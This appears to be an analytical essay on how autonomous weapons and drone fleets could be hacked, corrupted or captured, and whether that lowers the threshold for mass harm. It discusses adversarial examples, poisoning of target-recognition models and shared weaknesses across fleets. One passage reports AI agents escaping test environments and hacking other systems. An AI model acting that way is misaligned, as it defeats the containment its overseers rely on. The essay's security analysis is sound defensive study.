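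The Army pressed ahead with the network in May 2026, when a division used it in an exercise that included cyber and electromagnetic attacks. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes the exercise but gives no detail of how well the network withstood the attacks. In June the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer that all the applications share. More than one division will therefore rely on Anduril's software, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. A flaw in that software would be more valuable to an attacker as a result. By July officials were calling the network ready to scale. One of them argued in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than moving too fast.

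By August the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that every application now went through code scans and technical reviews before joining it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. During one test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically while staff investigated. Soldiers complained that an earlier version of the network made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Vendors have since redesigned the login.

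The new checks address two of the memo's main complaints, that nobody had vetted the outside applications and that nobody could see activity on the network. But the evidence for these checks comes from the Army and its suppliers. An Army test report on an exercise in January and February 2026 deferred a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). The GAO audit examined the network's schedule and cost but did not test its security. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the network by the end of fiscal year 2032.

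### Models that can be deceived or corrupted

Many autonomous weapons also rely on a model to recognise targets, and the model can fail even if the surrounding code is sound. An enemy may be able to cause such a failure with an object designed to be misidentified. Vignard gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. Researchers who make such alterations try to keep them too small for a person to notice. A model lacks robustness if small, deliberate changes like these alter its output. A similar trick might hide a tank from a weapon or make a harmless vehicle look like a tank. It would affect only encounters in which the weapon saw the altered object, and it would not let the enemy decide when the weapon launches or where it flies.

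Corrupting the model would have longer-lasting effects. Someone who tampers with the training examples could cause the weapon to overlook certain objects or attack the wrong ones on every flight. Developers can guard against this only if they have a trustworthy record of where the data came from and who changed it. The intruder would need a way to influence that data, and would still depend on the owner to send the weapon somewhere useful to the intruder.

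Such tampering would be hard to find. Vignard wrote in 2017 that nobody could verify that a neural network, the usual kind of model for recognising images, would perform as requested. Developers can test one on thousands of examples and catch frequent mistakes, but they are much more likely to miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

An enemy might also exploit how fast automated systems react to each other. Vignard recalls two online booksellers whose pricing programs kept responding to each other until they priced a biology textbook that normally cost less than $40 at more than $23 million. Both programs were following their rules correctly. An enemy could try to set off a similar spiral between military systems and cause fighting that nobody ordered, but could not reliably choose the victims.

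### Suppliers and staff

Armed forces often lack provenance for the civilian products they buy, meaning reliable knowledge of who made each part and what they put in it. Vignard warns of accidental errors and of back doors, which are hidden means of access added on purpose. A back door in a flight computer could let an intruder keep access even after every password is changed, whereas one in a camera might only spoil the picture. A small group planting a back door would struggle to predict, perhaps years ahead, which part will end up in which weapon.

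The Pentagon's testers have examined suppliers less closely than the weapons. The tests in GAO's 2018 review did not cover counterfeit parts. One team was not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network, although the weapon system used it. Officials told GAO that some programme offices might not know which industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines, their weapons contained. In 2026 DOT&E was still recommending that testers assess supply chains and the facilities where developers produce military software.

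Staff and visitors can get around defences that keep out a remote hacker. The Pentagon distinguishes insiders, who have permission to use a system, from "near-siders", who can physically reach it but have no permission to use it, such as visitors touring a warship. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but failed against insiders and near-siders. A non-state group may need less technical skill to get someone a job or a place on a tour than to break in from outside. What that person could gain depends on what is within reach, and access to one console does not by itself give control of a fleet.

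### Whether autonomy helps the intruder

Autonomy closes off some of these routes and opens others. If a weapon accepts no orders in flight, anyone trying to capture it must act before launch, in a depot, a developer's network or the update system. An owner can guard those places better than a weapon in flight.

An autonomous weapon needs software for everything a pilot would have done, and more code usually means more flaws. It also removes people who might notice a problem or refuse to take part. A pilot can see that a drone has turned towards a town, and a gun crew may refuse an order to shell its own side. If someone has altered an autonomous weapon's target list, no person is there to notice or refuse once it has launched.

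GAO's review gives some reason to doubt that human operators notice much. Operators overlooked intruders for weeks and treated crashes as routine, so removing operators would sometimes remove little protection. But spotting an intruder in a computer network takes training, whereas anyone watching a clear video can recognise a crowd of civilians and refuse to attack it. Better monitoring software could detect some of what people now notice, but it is harder to see what would replace their ability to refuse an attack.

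Autonomy therefore makes a drone harder to take over in flight but makes subverting it before launch more rewarding. Which effect matters more depends on the design. A drone with no receiver, whose crew checks the target data just before launch, may be harder to capture than a remotely controlled one. A fleet that accepts updates over a network and takes orders from a central program has the weaknesses of both the communication link and the model. A swarm that runs on software such as Saab's is closer to this kind of fleet.

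### AI and the skill needed to find flaws

All of this assumes that someone can find the flaws, which used to take specialists a long time. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines had to find and repair flaws within seconds instead of "the usual months". According to Vignard, the team behind the winning machine later received a Pentagon contract to look for flaws in military software. Experts built those machines for that one purpose, but general AI models can now do similar work, and far more people have access to them.

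On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

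AI helped PHP's defenders first because the people who found the flaws reported them. It also helped that a website's owner can often install a fix the same day. An armed force that needs months to test a fix would leave attackers far more time. If AI makes it faster to find flaws in weapons but not to fix them, it will probably help attackers more than it did with PHP.

AI can also do some of the hacking. In December 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The incidents suggest that some intrusions may not need a skilled person at each step. However, the agents came from leading laboratories, so the incidents do not show what a small group could do with the models it can get.

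Even without AI, groups can use discoveries that they could never have made themselves. In 2017 hackers leaked a stolen tool that a government agency had developed to exploit a software flaw. Others then built it into WannaCry, a program that locked people's computers and demanded a ransom.

Defenders are trying to use the same advances. At an Army forum in June 2026, a speaker urged engineers to replace slow security procedures with automation and AI, according to the U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026). A weapon's owner has an important advantage because it can give an AI model the complete code and design, while an outsider usually has only what has been leaked, published or recovered from downed weapons.

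### Closed military systems

The Texas helicopter and the PHP flaws are not good evidence that a small group could take control of a missile whose maker keeps its code secret. Anyone can download PHP's code and ask an AI model to examine it, but a group would first have to obtain a copy of the missile's code. The missile may also use encrypted navigation signals, have no direct connection to the internet and sit in a guarded building.

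Military systems are often less isolated than their owners believe. Several programme officials told GAO that their weapons were safer than other systems and typically had no direct internet connection, but GAO replied that weapons have more entry points than may be apparent, including radio and radar receivers. Many weapons also contain commercial or open-source software, so a flaw found in the public version may also exist in the weapon.

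Cheap drones are generally easier to examine than missiles. They use more civilian parts, and armies lose them in large numbers on ground that others can search. An armed group that found one of the unencrypted drones around Zaporizhzhia could study its code as Ukrainian experts did, using an AI model to make up for some of the expertise it lacked. The group might learn how the drone chooses targets and how to evade it but, as with Hezbollah's salvage, that alone would not let the group control any drone the owner still had.

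States have the best chance of breaking into the more closed systems because they can spend years trying. Rudd, the head of US Cyber Command, told senators in April 2026 that state-sponsored hackers were probing the Pentagon's networks and weapon systems. A non-state group might benefit if a state shared its findings or if someone stole them, as happened with the hacking tool used in the WannaCry attack.

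## How one breach could reach many weapons

WannaCry spread widely because many computers had the same flaw, so a tool that worked on one worked on the others. Fleets of weapons can have the same problem. Stealing one rifle doesn't give a thief access to others, but drones from one production line run the same code, and they may also accept the same secret key, take updates from the same server and contain parts from the same supplier. Any of these can be a shared weakness, meaning a flaw, secret or supplier common to many weapons that lets one breach affect them all.

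Some shared weaknesses expose more weapons than others. An intruder who knows of a flaw in the code still needs access to each machine, and one who has a shared key can command only the machines that a signal can reach. But an update server already has a route to every machine in its fleet, and a supplier may sell to several fleets or countries.

### Damage potential and human control

Scharre's idea of damage potential, which he developed mainly with accidents in mind, helps to estimate how bad a breach could be. Damage potential depends on the hazard of the task and on the time between a failure and its correction. A faulty self-driving car is more hazardous than a faulty toaster, and more hazardous on a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can cover. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has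 far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

Scharre isolates the effect of human control by imagining the same fault in several radar-hunting weapons, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. HARM, which has a human in the loop, flies for only about four and a half minutes. It can hit a wrong target only if one is in front of its sensor, and the crew can then stop firing. Harpy, which has no human in the loop, can search for more than two and a half hours. This gives it more chances to find a wrong target, and the crew may be unable to recall Harpys already in the air. But each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out, and might stay up for 8 to 24 hours. Scharre thinks the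 same drone's damage potential would be about as limited as HARM's if a person had to approve each target.

Supervised weapons fall somewhere in between, and the risk depends largely on where the supervisor is. A ship's crew can physically disable a gun on their own deck, but a remote supervisor can intervene only through software and a radio link. Scharre warns that a single hack could start the wrong attacks and lock the supervisor out.

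Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses its communications link. It may attack only targets that a person has already approved, which Scharre calls fail-safe, or it may keep selecting its own targets, which he calls fail-deadly. Jamming a fail-deadly weapon cuts it off from its human supervisor but does not stop it from attacking.

Capture can be more dangerous than an accident because an intruder can choose the target, while a faulty weapon attacks whatever happens to match its criteria. It can also take longer to correct, because the intruder has a reason to hide.

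### Mass fratricide

Scharre assesses a fleet by the combined damage that all the weapons of one type operating at once could do. He expects them to fail together, because a flaw in one machine's software is probably in every copy. He describes how eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. No test had revealed how the software would react to the crossing. One soldier's mistake can also kill many people, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake in the same way.

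Scharre's worst case is mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side at once. He draws on two Patriot missile accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The computer had misidentified the Tornado as a missile, the system for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, and the operator had trusted the computer. The Army then kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April another operator responded to a false missile track by bringing a Patriot to readiness, without realising or remembering that it would then fire automatically. It shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

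The operators did not prevent the shot in either case, but they stopped the weapon afterwards. Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down many more friendly aircraft. The invasion force had 60 Patriot batteries, and its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so a fault shared by the batteries would have had many opportunities to recur. This inference is reasonable but still a thought experiment, and Scharre cites no case in which a whole fleet of weapons attacked its own side.

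Scharre includes hacking among the causes because an enemy would have a strong incentive to turn an army's weapons against it, and because complex software has many flaws. The F-35 fighter, for example, has over 20 million lines of code. At the lowest error rates he cites, 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines, its software would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, although many would be useless to an intruder.

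Scharre also thinks people are harder to hack than machines. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably dismiss it as a trick, but an autonomous weapon will carry out any order that passes its checks.

Scharre was writing about enemy armies. An enemy could make many of the weapons attack their own side just by confusing their sensors. That would be a disaster for the army using them, but the enemy would not have captured the weapons. A terrorist group might prefer to aim them at civilians, which would be harder than making them malfunction.

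### A worked example with 1,000 machines

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 1,000 machines and an intruder has a 1 percent chance of breaching any one secret in a given year. If every machine accepts the same secret, the expected number of machines exposed each year is 10. But in any given year, there is a 99 percent chance that none are exposed and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 are.

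Now suppose the owner divides the fleet into 50 groups of 20, each with its own secret, and that breaching one secret does not help an intruder breach another. The expected number of exposed machines is still 10, because each machine still has a 1 percent chance of exposure. The chance that all 50 secrets stay safe is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 39 percent.

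The owner of the divided fleet will therefore have breaches much more often, but they will be small. In a year with any breach, the average number of machines exposed is about 25. The chance of exposing 100 or more machines in any given year falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7,000. An intruder could expose the whole fleet only by breaching all 50 secrets in the same year, and the chance of that is negligible (1 in 10^100).

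This protection disappears if all 50 groups take updates from one server that can alter every machine. The table also uses an assumed 1 percent chance that an intruder breaches the server.

| How the owner sets up the fleet | Expected machines exposed | Chance of any breach | Chance of exposing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared secret | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 separate secrets | 10 | 39% | Negligible |
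| One shared secret and one update server | About 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 separate secrets and one update server | About 20 | 40% | 1% |

With the server in place, separate secrets only halve the chance of exposing everything. Dividing the fleet into 500 groups instead of 50 would not lower it further, because the remaining 1 percent chance comes from the server alone. To reduce that, the owner would need a safer server, or several servers that did not depend on each other.

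A shared supplier can have the same effect. If one company's chip or program stores all 50 secrets, a flaw in it may expose every group. An intruder who breaches one group may also learn how to breach the next, so the chance of a second breach could be far higher than 1 percent.

A weapon exposed by a breach is not necessarily captured. It might be in storage or out of range, or it might need further approval before it attacks. Separate keys and authority that expires can also limit what an intruder gains from one secret.

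### One flaw and 7,000 robot vacuums

Something similar to the last row of the table happened to a civilian fleet of robot vacuums in early 2026. The Chinese drone maker DJI also makes the Romo, a vacuum with cameras and a microphone. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own Romo with a video-game controller. With an AI coding assistant's help, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and obtained the token, a digital pass that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune.

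Azdoufal found he could view live video from other people's homes. According to a social media post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the flaw affected more than 10,000 devices and also allowed control of the robots' movements.

Azdoufal's token was genuine, so authentication had worked, but access control had failed. According to DroneDJ (2026), DJI's servers gave him much broader permissions than he needed to access his own vacuum. Owners' separate tokens could not protect them, because every vacuum relied on the same servers to limit each user's access.

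In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI confirmed the flaw and said it also affected some of its power stations. DJI said its staff had found the problem in a routine review in late January, before two outside researchers reported it, whereas the social media post credits Azdoufal. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data.

DJI fixed the flaw without its customers having to do anything. Central control has the same advantage for weapons, because an army that can reach every drone through one server can repair them all quickly, provided it can test the repair in time.

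The comparison with weapons has limits. A vacuum is not built to hurt anyone, and customers connect to DJI's servers over the internet, while most weapons do not get their orders that way. The reports also do not describe Azdoufal driving thousands of vacuums at once, which one person with a game controller could hardly do. An autonomous weapon steers itself, so an intruder with access to thousands of them would be closer to controlling them all.

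### Mixed, offline and poorly integrated fleets

Real fleets often contain many different models. Ukraine bought 1.5 million drones in 2024, and hundreds of manufacturers in Ukraine made more than 96 percent of them. Euromaidan Press' *Chaotic drone arsenal gives Ukraine tactical surprise advantage* (2025) repeats a comparison of this arsenal to a "spilled toolbox". A Ukrainian representative told the defence news site TWZ that 280 companies make 550 models of ground robot. An intruder who found a flaw in one model might have no way into the others.

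But this variety causes problems for armies. Valerii Churkin, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, complained that differing parts and control systems make drones less effective and force operators to retrain for each new model. He called for dozens of standard models instead of hundreds of different ones (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Unified standards for unmanned systems are a pressing need*). He believes Russia has already gone through this stage and now improves and mass-produces a short list of models (Ukrinform, *Ukraine needs unification of uncrewed systems*). Ukraine has not yet reached that point, and its defence ministry approved 67 new ground-robot models in the first part of 2026 (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026*, 2026).

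The American military has struggled to integrate its drones, which also limits what an intruder could do, because software that cannot command a fleet for its owner is of little use to someone who breaks into it. Under Replicator, the Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Responsible Statecraft. In early 2025, Rear Admiral Christopher Sweeney of the US Navy was still complaining about the prospect of every fleet commander buying their own software or robots (Breaking Defense, 2025).

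Weapons kept offline can still be hacked, because they connect to other computers during maintenance. Scharre notes that USB drives are notorious for spreading malicious software through military systems. He accepts that keeping a weapon offline may make a breach somewhat less likely, but the owner then cannot recall it, so he considers fear of hacking a strange reason to choose full autonomy.

Lewis (2018) makes a more general objection in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA. He argues that many common fears about AI in war overlook the fact that armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process with other controls. His examples include runaway AI and a lack of accountability, but the point also applies to fleets. A thousand drones in a warehouse will attack nobody until crews arm and launch them, and the crews might stop if the first few went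 astray. A breach of 1,000 machines therefore does not necessarily lead to an attack by all of them. This is less reassuring in cases of subversion, because the owner then launches the weapons. Crews would also have no chance to stop after the first few if they launched all the drones together.

### Whether standard software is changing this

The Pentagon is now trying to standardise its unmanned systems, whose differences limit how far one breach can spread. In June 2026 Hegseth created a single manager for most unmanned systems outside the largest existing programmes, with authority over their autonomy and swarming software. The manager will enforce common technical standards and run a single marketplace for buying the systems, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy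 Overview* (2026) lists similar aims: common software and hardware, common controls for different vehicles, and a pipeline for sending software updates to units in the field.

In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for vehicles of any make (DIU, 2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the software to let one operator direct a mixed fleet, but had not published the results by 19 November. If the software works, someone who stole that operator's access might be able to command drones of many different makes.

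Companies are also putting the same software into different makers' drones. In July 2025 the defence software company Auterion (2025) announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits that turn manually operated drones into autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, has argued that drones need a common operating system, as computers and smartphones do, according to the defence publisher Janes. Janes also reported that the company's swarm software ran ten drones in a demonstration in Munich in December 2025, with three manufacturers taking part. The demonstration was small, and Auterion has an interest in making its product look universal. Even so, a fleet can include drones from different makers while most of them run one company's code.

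The Army is also expanding its NGC2 network, which runs on Anduril's Lattice software platform. An Army official rated the network's early prototype "very high risk". Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the October contract will extend the network to more units, starting with I Corps.

A standard can allow for several suppliers by specifying how products exchange data and leaving each company to write its own code. In his memo, Hegseth calls for open standards of this kind, which should make it easier to replace a supplier, and tells officials to harden supply chains against infiltration. Some American programmes do spread the work among companies. The Air Force has hired two companies to build its first drone wingmen, and six others will compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air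 Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The Pentagon also plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

None of these announcements gives the number of weapons that will accept the same key or take updates from the same server. Buying from several suppliers reduces the danger only if their products do not depend on the same parts or servers. An army could buy its 60,000 drones from ten companies and still expose all of them to one breach if they shared an update server.

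## What it takes to cause mass harm

One breach may expose thousands of drones to capture, but this makes mass harm easier only if the drones give a group something it would otherwise lack. Mass harm here means killing or gravely injuring hundreds of people or more in one operation. The resource threshold is the minimum a group would need to cause such harm, in people, money, skill, material and time.

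Much of the literature uses a far higher threshold for mass harm. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, count only catastrophes that kill at least a million people. They conclude that swarms of autonomous weapons are unlikely to kill that many in the near future. This does not rule out smaller attacks, such as one that kills 500 people.

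Small groups have already caused mass harm without autonomous weapons. On 11 September 2001, 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in an attack that the 9/11 Commission estimated cost $400,000 to $500,000. They captured four airliners and needed a trained pilot for each. Autonomous weapons would therefore make mass harm easier only if they let a group succeed with fewer people, less money or less training than the hijackers had, or made success more likely.

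### How the scarcest resource sets the limit

A group's scarcest resource limits the size of the attack it can carry out. If it has the money for an attack that would kill 1,000 people, the staff for one that would kill 500 and the skill for one that would kill 10, it can kill about 10. In general, the number of people a group can kill is the smallest value of *a/r* across all the resources, where *a* is the amount of a resource the group has and *r* is the amount each death requires.

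This is a simplification, because some resources can replace others. Money buys material and sometimes expertise, and a patient group can learn by trial and error. A group also needs secrecy, because police who discover a plot can stop it however rich the plotters are. Secrecy is the hardest resource to buy, and every recruit and large purchase makes discovery more likely.

A weapon that saves labour helps a group that is short of people, but it does little for a group that lacks skill unless it also does the skilled work.

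### Why needing many people holds a group back

An organisation that needs many people must find, persuade, train and usually pay them. It must also keep them quiet. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2 percent chance of giving it away, by confessing, boasting or getting arrested, and that these chances are independent. A plot involving 10 people then stays secret about 82 percent of the time, one involving 100 people about 13 percent, and one involving 1,000 people almost never. Real plotters improve their odds by telling most members very little, but that makes the work harder to coordinate.

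Members of a group may also refuse to carry out an attack, though people disagree about how much protection this offers. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a 2017 forum post, Bogosian draws on his service in an artillery unit to argue that soldiers seldom weigh the morality of a killing. In his account, one person requests fire, others check the coordinates, and the gun crew fires, each doing a small job correctly without anyone deliberating about the whole attack.

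The need to recruit many people limits a terrorist cell much more than a state. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide drew well over a hundred thousand people into the killing, many of them armed with clubs and farm tools. The organisers controlled the government and the radio, and could recruit in the open. A secret group has to approach people one at a time, and any of them might go to the police.

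### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is a useful benchmark because it had far more people and money than most terrorist groups. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalyptic war and wanted weapons that could kill on that scale. By the mid-1990s the movement had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. Estimates of its assets range from several hundred million dollars to over a billion. It recruited science graduates and spent years trying to make biological and chemical weapons, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

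On 20 March 1995, Aum members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Fourteen people died, including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. More than 5,000 people went to hospital, though doctors classed only about 50 as severely or critically ill. By that count, even Aum's best-known attack fell short of mass harm as defined here. Including lasting psychological injury and damage to eyesight would raise the count. Aum's attack in Matsumoto in 1994 had killed eight people.

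Aum had enough money and followers, but not the skill to make its weapons work as intended. Its leaders also hurried the subway attack because they expected police raids.

The group avoided exposure for longer than the arithmetic above might suggest for its size. Only a small circle knew about the weapons, the leadership had a member murdered when he wanted to leave, and the police were slow to investigate a registered religion. But at least one member may have refused to take part. Kyle Olson, an American specialist who studied the group, wrote in 1999 that it had planned another subway attack five days earlier, but that the person who was to fill the devices apparently had qualms and used something harmless.

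Aum is only one case, and its difficulties were with chemistry and biology rather than machines. A labour-saving weapon would probably have helped it little if it had to design and build the weapon itself, but a finished, working one would have supplied what it lacked.

### The argument that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, set out the argument in an online post in 2020. It has two premises and a conclusion:

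1. A weapon of mass destruction is one through which a single person's decision can directly kill many people, with very little support of the kind an army provides.
2. Some autonomous weapons designed to attack people would allow this.
3. Those weapons are therefore weapons of mass destruction.

Aguirre limits the claim to weapons aimed at people. He worries less about those built to attack crewed military vehicles and bases, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate. He argues that with guns, tanks and aircraft, the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people doing the killing, but not with autonomous weapons. He also argues that a programmable weapon weakens or removes all the things that usually stop one person from killing another: technical difficulty, fear of getting caught, physical danger and moral aversion.

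The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first is open to challenge because it classes weapons by how few people they need. In 1948 a UN commission instead classed them by effect, naming atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive power. Aguirre's definition would also cover a large truck bomb, such as the one Timothy McVeigh used to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. American prosecutors charged McVeigh with using a weapon of mass destruction, but few diplomats would put his bomb in the same class as a nuclear warhead.

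Experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons count as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in drone swarms, concluded in a study for the US Air Force that swarms of armed, fully autonomous drones do. According to Maas and colleagues, he thinks such swarms could match the death and destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not that of most larger nuclear weapons. The University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military* reports that Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, doubts that small anti-personnel weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn argues that if the swarms are classified this way, existing treaties would apply to them and using them might justify military intervention. For the resource threshold, though, the classification matters less than whether the second premise is true.

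That premise is about using the weapons, not producing them. A small crew can also launch a nuclear missile, but only after thousands of people have designed, built and maintained it. Similarly, one person might be able to launch a large swarm that no small group could have produced.

### Russell's argument about scale

In *Robots in war*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) wrote that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people, but only in the hands of a million soldiers with something like a whole state behind them. A million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people to acquire and program them". He adds that machines can't be bribed or moved by pleas for mercy. A campaign website, *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, makes the same point about scale by noting that an army that buys twice as many guns must also find twice as many soldiers to fire them.

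Whether a few people could cause mass harm with autonomous weapons depends largely on how they would acquire a million of them. In June 2023, Russell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that a small group could launch as many autonomous weapons as it could afford, and imagined that each might eventually cost as little as a landmine, about £6. But he did not think that the jihadist group ISIS could have set up a factory to make millions of them. ISIS could convert civilian drones, as it had already done, but he saw no particular advantage in autonomy at that small scale, because human pilots would do better.

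He worried that states would mass-produce the weapons, which would then spread as small arms have. He put the number of AK-47 rifles outside government hands at about 100 million. This argument is narrower and easier to defend than the one about a few people and a million weapons. It implies that the danger from non-state groups depends largely on what governments build and how well they guard it.

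### What the cost comparison leaves out

Aguirre also compared the cost of such weapons with that of nuclear weapons. He estimated the cost per death by doubling the price of a weapon to cover delivery, then dividing by the share of weapons that would succeed. With a guessed price of $100 and a success rate of 50 percent, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. He judged this about as cost-effective as a nuclear strike, with far lower development costs.

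The calculation uses a price of $100, which he thought a manufacturer might reach with near-future technology and production on a huge scale, so it assumes the factory already exists. It also assumes that the hundred-thousandth death is no harder to cause than the first, although survivors would take shelter and the authorities would respond. It doesn't separately count the cost of staff, testing, storage or secrecy. These omissions matter less for a state with an arms industry than for a terrorist cell, which could not buy at a state's prices.

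Maas and colleagues compared his total with published cost estimates for existing weapons, including $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead. They concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so, and might appeal to some buyers because they need no fissile material. They also thought a non-state group would find it hard to prepare a global-scale attack unnoticed.

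In the discussion under Bogosian's post, one contributor dismissed the idea of cheap killing by drone because a bullet costs about a quarter of a dollar. Another replied that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour, which autonomous weapons reduce. The reply is correct about using the weapons, but it doesn't cover the labour of making or obtaining them.

### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

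In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists obtain tiny autonomous drones and mass killings follow around the world. Russell appears at the end to ask for support for a ban. Scharre responded in IEEE Spectrum the next month. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which contains the opening of his article, he calls the film effective propaganda but a failed argument.

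Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes Scharre's objections to four assumptions about people and governments in the film of that name. He did not dispute that the technology was feasible. The film assumes that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. Scharre rated them "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He pointed out that governments were already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

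He also conceded that nothing could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nothing can keep them from driving cars into crowds. But he doubted that they would ever have such weapons in the numbers and of the quality the film shows.

Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues replied in January 2018. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces passages from the reply, in which they argued that an arms race would shift power to non-state groups, because treaties and trade restrain states but not those groups. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they also argued that countries have reasons to build large drone armies and that drones are hard to defend against.

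Scharre concluded in CNAS (2018) that people who agree about the technology can still disagree about politics and institutions. He partly conceded the point about coordination. Armed groups had just launched several drones or explosive boats at once in Syria and the Red Sea, and he predicted more such attacks.

By then the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre accepted that terrorists could build crude weapons, and Russell later accepted that terrorists could not run a factory for advanced ones. They still disagreed about whether states would mass-produce weapons suited to killing crowds, and whether those weapons would stay under state control.

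### Bogosian on hacking and refusal

Bogosian accepts that someone might hack an autonomous weapon, but argues that this need not be worse than hacking a power plant or a crewed vehicle. He writes that such attacks are rare because military equipment is "generally well hardened and difficult to access" compared with civilian equipment.

The first part of this is a fair test, because autonomy adds to the danger only if a captured autonomous weapon does more harm than whatever else the intruder could have captured. GAO's review a year later contradicted the second part's claim about hardening, at least for American weapons under development. The remaining argument is that the weapons are difficult to access, which is a real obstacle for a group with no inside help.

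He also expects that a machine able to reason as well as the soldier it replaces would be just as sceptical of strange and apparently unlawful orders. If so, there would still be a check on such orders. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that armed forces would build such a machine. Weapons that cannot disobey their commanders remove an existing barrier to atrocities, though weapons that can disobey are also dangerous. The Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia are consistent with his expectation, since nothing in the Ukrainian experts' account suggests that the drones' software could judge whether an attack was right.

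A contributor to the discussion argued that new weapons rarely shift the balance between different types of group, because all of them can use the weapons. Counter-terrorism agencies would have drones too. The reply was that guns, explosives and nuclear weapons all increased the number of civilians a group of a given size could kill. Both points can be true, because a government may keep the same lead over a terrorist group while the group's worst possible attack becomes deadlier.

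### Turchin's four conditions

Alexey Turchin, who studies threats to human survival, tried to turn the objections into conditions. Maas and colleagues report that he and a co-author, David Denkenberger, expected autonomous weapons to cause broad instability rather than global catastrophe. In his 2018 paper on drone swarms, he argues that they could become a global catastrophic risk if four things were true:

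1. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing.
2. Drones become extremely cheap, costing less than a dollar each.
3. Defences against drones lag behind the drones.
4. Armed forces around the world come to treat swarms able to kill civilians as a strategic weapon.

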